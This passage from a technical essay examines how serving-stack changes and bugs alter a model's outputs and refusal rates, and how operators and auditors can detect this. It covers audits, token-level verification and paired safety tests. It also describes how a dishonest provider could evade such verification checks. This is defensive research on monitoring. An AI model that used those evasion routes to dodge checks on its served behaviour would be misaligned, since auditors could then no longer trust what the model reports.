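The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, says it lasted 56.5 hours for the two Opus models.

The third fault began as a rounding problem. Claude's software computed token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler (the program that translates code for the chip) moved some steps to FP32 for speed. Two steps that had to agree on the most probable token could then disagree, and when they did, that token was dropped from the list of candidates. In a simplified example, one step records the highest probability as 0.501 and another rounds it to 0.5. A filter that keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.501 then discards the most probable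 token.

Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the sampling code and, believing they had fixed the cause, removed the workaround. This exposed a second bug, in a fast approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic replaced the routine with an exact one that was slightly slower.

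This kind of fault could affect refusals that ordinary rounding error can't. A logit margin of 5 protects a refusal from small errors in the scores but not from software that deletes the top token, although the next token might still open a refusal. Anthropic's account supports the claims that outputs and quality differed, but it gives no refusal rates for the affected period, so the effect on safety is unknown.

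### Why the tests missed them

Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model, and releases the change to a small group. These checks missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms varied between platforms. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models only on September 12, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

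A calculation with invented numbers shows how noise can hide such a fault. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, and a fault touches 0.8% of requests and turns half of those answers from right to wrong. The score falls by 0.4 percentage points. The standard error of the score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

so the loss would disappear in ordinary variation. At 16% of requests, the score would fall by 8 points, which the same benchmark would probably detect, but only if someone ran it during those hours and through the same routing system that customers used. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

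### Other incidents, including 2026

OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its programming agent, in the autumn of 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse in evaluations, and OpenAI removed it. A bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format, made the model switch languages mid-sentence. The team believes that this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also found two extra newline characters in the text sent to the model, and concluded that they did not affect performance.

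Use by OpenAI's own staff had given no immediate sign of the problems. During the investigation, the company moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced new complaints to the software around the model. The API and the inference layer were unaffected. On March 4, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made the program discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss from that instruction, but scores fell by 3% on one evaluation in a broader set run later. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by April 20.

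Someone who tested the same models through the API during those weeks would have missed all of this, because Claude Code users were getting a different system, even though the weights and arithmetic were sound.

Some faults appear only on a busy server. The Chinese company Zhipu AI received reports that its GLM-5 models gave garbled and repetitive answers in long programming tasks, but could not reproduce the faults in a standard test environment. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* (2026), an unsigned news summary of the company's own account, says that engineers reproduced them only when they simulated the live service's load. They found two timing errors in the key-value cache. The software could reassign a cancelled request's memory while data for that request were still arriving, and the chip could start calculating before the cached data had finished loading.

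A write that arrives after its memory has been reassigned to another request breaks the usual separation between requests that share a server. It changes the numbers in the other request's calculation, not just the order of the arithmetic, and the resulting error can be far larger than a rounding difference.

### Testing an API by its answers

Most customers see only a service's answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a statistical test for this situation. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and samples several answers to each. The test then compares answers to the same prompt, character by character. If k is the number of positions at which two answers match, the test statistic is

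D = (mean k among reference answers) + (mean k among API answers) − 2 × (mean k between the two groups)

If the service runs the same model, its answers resemble the reference answers as much as the reference answers resemble each other, and D is close to zero.

Suppose the reference model answers "cat" and "car", and the API answers "dog" and "dot". The auditor can shuffle the four answers into new pairs to see what D would be if their origin made no difference.

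| Pairs | Matches in first pair | Matches in second pair | Mean matches between pairs | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, car / dog, dot (actual) | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| cat, dot / car, dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| cat, dog / car, dot | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | −2.5 |

The actual grouping gives the largest D, but with only three possible groupings this would happen by chance a third of the time. In their audit, Gao and colleagues used 200 or 250 answers from each side and a 1% significance level. In earlier simulations with ten answers per prompt and a 5% significance level, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. The test was much worse at telling FP16 from FP32, but this matters little here because most operators would accept either.

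In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine companies, covering four Llama models. A service failed only if it differed from both the full-precision and the FP16 version of Meta's weights. Eleven failed: all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon Bedrock, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Together AI had disclosed that it quantized its models, yet all its services passed, so a pass doesn't prove that nothing has changed. Gao and colleagues disclose that their co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, and they say that no provider knew of the research before publication.

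On one task, the outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Larger differences in output tended to go with larger differences in accuracy on a programming test, but they explained only 39% of the variation. The audit is therefore strong evidence that outputs differed, but weaker evidence about their quality. It did not measure refusals, and the services may have changed in the more than two years since.

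*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test to compare three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known commercial models, with the official services. At one, the answers sold as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official models' answers on mathematics and science questions. The comparison also included AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two sets of harmful requests. A statistical difference on these requests could come from the wording of the refusals alone, so showing a difference in safety requires counting the refusals.

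### Moonshot's checks on other providers

The developer of an open-weight model does not control most of the inference stacks that serve it to users. Moonshot AI has therefore released tools for checking other companies' versions of its Kimi models. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* (2025) focuses on tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to run a search or a program, and reports significant differences between providers.

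As EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes the method, the software sends Moonshot's test prompts to a provider and compares the responses with those of the official service. One of its measures is the F1 score for the decision to call a tool. With P the share of the provider's tool calls that the official service also made, and R the share of the official calls that the provider also made,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

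Some providers of Kimi K2 scored between 61% and 72% on Moonshot's measure of similarity, an F1 score that compares when the provider and the official service call a tool. For example, if the official service calls a tool on 100 prompts and the provider on 80, with 60 in common, then precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is 67%. Sampling alone makes some decisions vary, so a perfect score is not a realistic target. A second measure checks whether each call has a valid format, which is a more direct sign of quality.

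A model can score poorly even when its weights are undamaged, for example because its chat template is wrong. A chat template turns a conversation into the exact sequence of tokens that the model reads, including the markers between turns. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a guest post on the vLLM blog, describes an attempt to match in vLLM the near-perfect tool calling of Kimi K2 on Moonshot's own service. It advises users to get copies of the model with updated chat templates. Template errors might also affect refusals, because a wrong template can alter the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn, where *Any-Depth Alignment* found the clearest internal signs of harm.

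Moonshot AI later released a broader tool alongside its K2.6 model. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd benchmark scores users reported to wrong sampling settings, but also reports widespread differences between the official API and other providers beyond those cases. The tool first checks that a provider enforces the right settings, then tests image reading, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The long answers are meant to expose cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, and none of its six checks covers refusals.

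### Checking the computation despite harmless noise

An auditor who has the weights can examine individual tokens, which is more sensitive than comparing samples of whole answers. Rerunning the request and requiring identical text would fail many honest providers, because batching and different chips change the rounding. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation exist, but one recent system needs about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

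Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, instead measure how far each token is from the one that a trusted copy would have chosen. Their method relies on a common way of sampling. The software adds a random number g(i) to the logit of each token i, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

z(i) = logit(i) + T × g(i)

If the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, they get the same g for every token. The auditor feeds the provider's whole answer through the trusted copy in one pass, which is faster than generating it again. For each position, with v the auditor's top token and c the provider's token,

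score = z(v) − z(c)

Suppose the auditor's totals are 5.30 for "Paris", 5.25 for "The" and 3.10 for "Rome". The score is 0 if the provider chose "Paris" and 0.05 if it chose "The", a difference that rounding could easily explain. "Rome" scores 2.20 and is much more suspicious. More than 98% of tokens from an honest provider match exactly, so the auditor caps extreme scores and averages over many tokens.

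No universal cutoff separates noise from a wrong model, so the auditor runs the correct model on several acceptable set-ups, records the average scores, and sets the cutoff so that honest batches rarely exceed it. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for false alarms in at most 1% of honest batches. The table gives the 99th percentile of the token scores, which only one token in 100 exceeds.

| What the provider ran | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
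|---|---|---|
| Correct model, same type of chip (H200) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correct model, A100 chip | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Correct model, Hugging Face software | 0.00 | 2.26 |
| FP8 key-value cache | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 4-bit weights | 1.04 | 1.35 |
| Wrong random seed | 5.58 | 4.27 |

For Llama, any reasonable cutoff separates honest runs from quantized ones. For Qwen, a mixture-of-experts model, the correct weights running in Hugging Face's software scored higher than the 4-bit version in vLLM. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main set of honest examples. They argue that users must decide whether a difference that large is acceptable.

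With those runs left out, detection on Qwen depended on the number of tokens. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance).

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

A second version of the method compares activations, which the provider compresses with a random projection and sends with the answer. It detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens. But it can't check the sampling step, so a provider could write any text and then compute matching activations for it. It also requires the provider to change its software.

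### What such checks can miss

Outsiders can't use either version on a model with secret weights, such as Claude, but the company that owns the model can. Without a shared seed, the version that compares tokens works only on answers produced at temperature 0, so a dishonest provider could run the correct model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at other temperatures. The version that compares activations needs no shared seed. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

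Rare faults are also hard to catch. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, 100 spot checks have a 55% chance of including at least one bad answer, and averaging it with 99 good ones would dilute the evidence. When follow-up requests return to the same server, as they did at Anthropic, an auditor might never reach a faulty server. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that disturbed 1% of tokens. On Qwen, the ordinary average missed the mildest form of the bug, but a score that counted only the most extreme tokens detected it within 10,000 tokens. The trusted copy must also run on sound software, since a copy with the same bug would match the provider's output.

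In November 2025, the team checked five public services for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0. Groq's answers were close to the BF16 reference, and Silicon Flow's were close to an FP8 version, which is what it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt (standing instructions the model reads before the user's message), which probably explains much of their divergence. The scores don't measure whether those answers were worse or less safe.

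| Evidence | Outputs differ? | Quality differs? | Safety differs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Tibo, on Codex | Yes | Slightly, on some hardware | Not reported |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes, for 11 of 31 services | Partly, on one programming test | Not measured |
| Equality test in *Real Money, Fake Models* | Yes, for two models at one reseller | Not measured by this test | Not measured by this test |
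| Moonshot AI, on Kimi providers | Yes | Yes, on benchmarks | Not measured |
| Karvonen and colleagues, five services | Yes, clearly for three | Not measured | Not measured |

A match is more useful for safety than a mismatch. If a service passes a sensitive check over many tokens, a refusal rate measured on the trusted copy should roughly apply to the service too, provided the service handles harmful requests the same way it handles the requests in the check. If it fails, the old refusal rate may no longer apply, but the failure doesn't show whether the service refuses more or less often.

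## How should the deployed system be tested for safety?

Operators should test refusals on the inference stack that serves users, but they don't need to repeat every safety test after every change. Switching to a new number format can remove most of a model's refusals, so it warrants a full set of tests. Changing the batch size affects so few answers that a short comparison with the previous setup is usually enough. For many other changes, nobody has measured the effect on refusals, so operators have to use judgment.

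### The case for testing what users get

A refusal rate describes the stack it was measured on. In the batching study, Kadadekar argues that safety testing should follow systems benchmarking, where engineers repeat a test when a change alters how the software runs.

The best evidence for this view comes from quantization. In Kadadekar's audit, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points in nine of the 51 combinations while quality scores held up. Kadadekar also compared 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure. In every pairing, the two moved together for some models and in opposite directions for others. An operator therefore can't use a quality score to estimate refusals in a new model, even roughly. Kadadekar recommends running quality and safety tests in parallel.

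Some faults exist only in production. A safety test on a separate research server could have missed all three faults in Anthropic's production systems in 2025. To catch such faults, an operator has to send test prompts through the same public route that customers' requests take.

### The case against

One objection is that there are too many stacks to test. A company that uses three types of chip, two weight formats, two cache formats and six batch sizes would have 72 combinations, and they keep changing. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code in about six weeks, and each affected quality. Thorough evaluations can't keep up, since the European Union's code of practice for AI developers suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of severe risks.

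Operators can reduce the number of combinations to 12 in this example by using batch-invariant kernels, which make the batch size irrelevant. They can't safely reduce it further by testing only the format with the fewest bits, because some 4-bit versions in Kadadekar's audit lost far more refusals than 2-bit versions of other models.

Computing costs are a weaker objection, since a run of 1,900 prompts with 200-token answers produces only 380,000 tokens. People's time costs more, but a paired test needs little of it: in the batching study, only about one answer in 500 needed review by hand.

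A more serious problem is that the test's error may be larger than the effect being measured. The two judge models in the quantization audit disagreed on about 10% of answers, roughly 60 times the estimated 0.16% rate of flips caused by batching. For one 4-bit version of Mistral-7B, phrase matching and the judge model gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart.

Comparing a model with itself removes much of this error, but if the judge gives a refusal and a harmful answer the same label, the comparison will still miss a real change from one to the other. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the answers whose labels did not change.

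Finally, a developer's safety margin may already cover small losses. If its case for releasing a model assumes that one harmful request in 20 will succeed, one additional success in 600 hardly matters. This is a good reason not to worry about batching, which in the largest test produced more changes toward refusal than toward compliance. The argument is weak for quantization, where a loss of 12 percentage points would more than triple the assumed success rate. A developer also can't know how large a margin it needs until it has measured how much its stacks differ.

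### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies that provide the most capable models, and its voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to a small number of companies. The drafters assumed 5 to 15, according to a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text. Advice on a neighbour's burglar alarm would probably fall outside the four risks that every company signing the code must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

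In an introductory principle of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask companies to consider the software around a model and the computing resources available when it runs, because these can affect how well safeguards work. This is the closest the chapter comes to addressing quantization, which it does not name.

Companies that sign must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They must repeat it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" their case for the model's safety. Examples include material changes in a model's capabilities or behavioral tendencies, such as those from further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. If companies make such a change deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before users get the change. They must also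 update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose.

A 4-bit version that refuses 12 points less often has arguably changed its behavioral tendencies. But the company would discover this only by testing that version, and a new number format does not automatically require a test. The company could make a new format one of its own trigger points for testing. It could also include a new format in the list of conditions under which its safety case would no longer hold, which the code already requires it to write.

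Another provision could make lost refusals easier to miss. A company can skip outside evaluation of a version that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The version must score no higher on quick tests of general and risk-related capability, and rounding usually lowers these scores slightly. It must also have no known differences that would foreseeably raise the risk, but a company that has not tested refusals may not know of any. Companies are asked to allow for uncertainty here, which is a reason to test refusals.

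The code's standards for evaluations come closer to requiring a test of the deployed inference stack, because results must be a reasonable guide to the model's behavior outside the test. Companies can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from real use, and that document could include a description of the inference stack.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include quantization among the techniques a provider may use while developing a model. A version quantized by the provider counts as the same model, so the duty to continuously assess risks also covers it.

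The position is different when another company does the quantizing. That company takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rule of thumb is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, and the original belongs to the highest-risk class, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. Running a million tokens of calibration text through a model like Kimi K3 takes about

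10⁶ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10¹⁷ operations

The threshold is more than 15 million times this amount. A hosting company could therefore remove most of a model's refusals by quantizing it and still not count as a provider under the rule of thumb. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could give more weight to the change in risk than to the amount of computation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most modifications fall below the threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce the providers' duties with fines since August 2, 2026.

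These gaps could matter outside Europe too. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, suggested when the code came out that it might shape expectations for frontier AI worldwide.

California's SB 53, by contrast, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Switching a model to 4-bit weights therefore requires a new report only if the switch counts as a substantial modification. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) writes that the largest developers must also publish a framework describing, among other things, how they assess risks and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model.

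The law covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review. A company that only hosts other developers' models does not meet this definition, no matter how it changes their number format.

### A paired test, step by step

A paired test runs the same prompts on two stacks and compares the two answers to each prompt. The procedure below broadly follows Kadadekar's protocol and adds a repeated reference run and a wider check of the labels.

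1. **Choose the reference.** This is the stack on which the developer ran its full safety evaluation. The evaluator records its weight format, software versions, settings and chips.
2. **Choose the prompts.** The harmful set should include ambiguous requests as well as obvious ones, because ambiguous requests tend to be less stable. Besides Kadadekar's capability questions, the controls should include harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look safe.
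3. **Run the reference twice.** The differences between the two runs show how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.
4. **Run the served stack.** The prompts go through the public route at a normal load, with the template and settings that users get.
5. **Score the answers blind.** In one of the batching experiments, the judge model saw only the prompt and the answer, so it could not favor one condition.
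6. **Check the labels.** People review every flip and a random sample of the unchanged labels, also without knowing which stack produced which answer.
7. **Count the flips in each direction.** An unsafe flip goes from refusal to compliance, and a safe flip goes from compliance to refusal.

Suppose 1,000 harmful prompts give these results:

| | Served stack refuses | Served stack complies |
|---|---|---|
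| Reference refuses | 932 | 18 |
| Reference complies | 6 | 44 |

The refusal rate falls from 95.0% to 93.8%. McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain a fall of this size. It ignores the 976 prompts with unchanged labels and asks whether the flips are lopsided. With b unsafe flips and c safe flips, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (18 − 6)² / 24 = 6.0

If the two stacks had the same refusal rate, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the loss is probably real. An exact calculation is better with so few flips. If each flip were a fair coin toss, 24 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 6 only 2.3% of the time.

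The test detects only a net change. If 20 answers flipped in each direction, the statistic would be zero, even though the model had answered 20 harmful requests it previously refused. The evaluator should report both counts with the test result and look closely at any unsafe flip on a very dangerous request.

Some evaluators test only the prompts that the reference refused and count how many refusals disappear on the served stack. If the service samples its tokens, some would disappear even if nothing had changed. To account for this, the evaluator can count how many of the same refusals disappear in the second reference run and compare the two numbers.

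### How many prompts are enough?

If each prompt has a probability p of flipping, the chance of seeing no flips in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs enough prompts to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

An operator who sees no flips in about 1,900 prompts can conclude that the flip rate on prompts of this kind is probably below 0.16%, the batching estimate. Seeing no flips in 100 prompts would rule out only rates above about 3%.

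A stack that meets the limit can still fail this test. If its true flip rate is 0.08%, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing 1,900 prompts without a flip. After one flip, the evaluator needs about 4.7/p prompts in total, or roughly 3,000 here, to reach the same conclusion.

Large losses can be detected with far fewer prompts than small ones. The table gives the approximate number of prompts needed for McNemar's test to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The flip rates are invented, but the first and last rows match the sizes of the smaller quantization losses and the batching effect.

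| Unsafe flips | Safe flips | Net loss of refusals | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2% | 12 points | 85 |
| 4% | 1% | 3 points | 430 |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 point | 1,570 |
| 0.13% | 0.03% | 0.1 points | 12,600 |

Pairing makes small losses much easier to detect. If the two runs used separate sets of prompts, an evaluator would need about 14,700 prompts in each to detect a fall from 90% to 89%, because with fewer, ordinary variation between the sets could hide it.

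Sampling removes much of this advantage. In Larsen's experiment at temperature 1, 5.8% of answers differed from the most common label for their prompt. At that rate, up to 11% of labels could change between two runs of the same stack. McNemar's test would remain valid because these random flips are equally likely in both directions. However, detecting a one-point loss could take about 8,600 prompts. It is more efficient to compare the stacks with greedy decoding first, then check the users' settings with several answers per prompt.

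Finding no significant difference between two stacks does not prove that they are equally safe, because the test may have been too small. To support a claim of equivalence, the evaluator has to set the largest acceptable loss in advance, such as one point, and then show that the confidence interval excludes any larger loss. Kadadekar notes that the quantization audit did not include such a test for every combination.

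### Why benchmark rates don't carry over to real traffic

The flip rate depends on which prompts the evaluator chooses. When Kadadekar repeated the first batching experiment with a smaller prompt set chosen to include more sensitive cases, safety labels changed in 1.68% of cases, up from 0.51%. Both figures come from automated scoring, so they include false flips. Real users' harmful requests could be closer to or further from the refusal boundary than the prompts in either set.

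The number of harmful answers also depends on how often people make harmful requests:

extra harmful answers = requests × share harmful × share refused × unsafe flip rate

Suppose a service gets 10 million requests a day, 0.1% of them are harmful, the model normally refuses 95% of those, and 0.1% of the refusals flip to harmful answers. That adds 9.5 harmful answers a day. If only 0.01% of the requests are harmful, the increase is about one a day, although the benchmark result is the same. Flips from harmful answers to refusals would offset some of this increase, and the count doesn't reflect how dangerous each answer is.

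The risk is also harder to estimate because users can repeat a request. If a sampled model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, someone who asks 20 times has an 18% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If a change to the stack raises the rate to 2%, the chance rises to 33%. A test that samples one answer per prompt would measure only the one-point difference.

A paired test is best for comparing the safety of two stacks. Estimating actual harm requires data from the deployed service, such as a privacy-protected sample of real requests.

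### Which changes call for a new test?

The choice of test depends on how much a change can affect refusals, whether the effect lasts, and whether a test before release could detect it. The table applies these criteria to the findings so far.

| Change | Evidence on safety behavior | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| New weight format, rounding method or calibration data | Losses of up to 68 points in small models, none in some others | Full safety tests |
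| New format for the key-value cache | Mistral-7B lost 15% of its refusals with little loss of quality | Full safety tests |
| New chat template, system prompt or sampling code | Effect on refusals not isolated | Short paired test |
| New type of chip, kernel or serving software | Effect on refusals not isolated | Short paired test |
| New batch size | About 0.16% of answers flipped in small models | Short paired test, or none with batch-invariant kernels |
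| Random or induced hardware faults | Little average effect from random faults, but rare faults can do serious harm | Monitoring |

A short paired test might use about 400 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, which gives a good chance of detecting a three-point loss. A significant loss, or even one confirmed unsafe flip on a request for help with a weapon of mass destruction, should trigger the full tests. For a new number format, the short test can give an early warning but should not replace the full tests, because a model might still refuse plain requests while losing its resistance to jailbreaks.

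Testing before release can't catch a hardware fault that appears months later, so operators also have to monitor the deployed system. Besides checking the weights and the memory error counters, they can send a fixed set of prompts through the public route. With 50 prompts an hour, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests at random would affect about ten test prompts a day. Each prompt should start a new session so that they reach different servers.

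The evidence is strongest for the top and bottom of this ranking. But most of the evidence on new weight formats comes from small models, and the developer's own tests of Beam, a much larger model, found almost no loss at 4 bits. Requiring full tests for every new format is therefore a cautious choice, and a developer with several clean results on similar models could reasonably start with the short test.

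The middle rows are based mostly on judgment. A wrong chat template could plausibly do more damage than a new batch size, since it changes the model's input. A new chip usually changes only the rounding, but Anthropic's compiler fault shows that chip-specific software can introduce much larger errors. The three-point target is also a choice. A company whose model could give real help with a biological weapon should aim for a much smaller loss on those requests, which requires a larger test.
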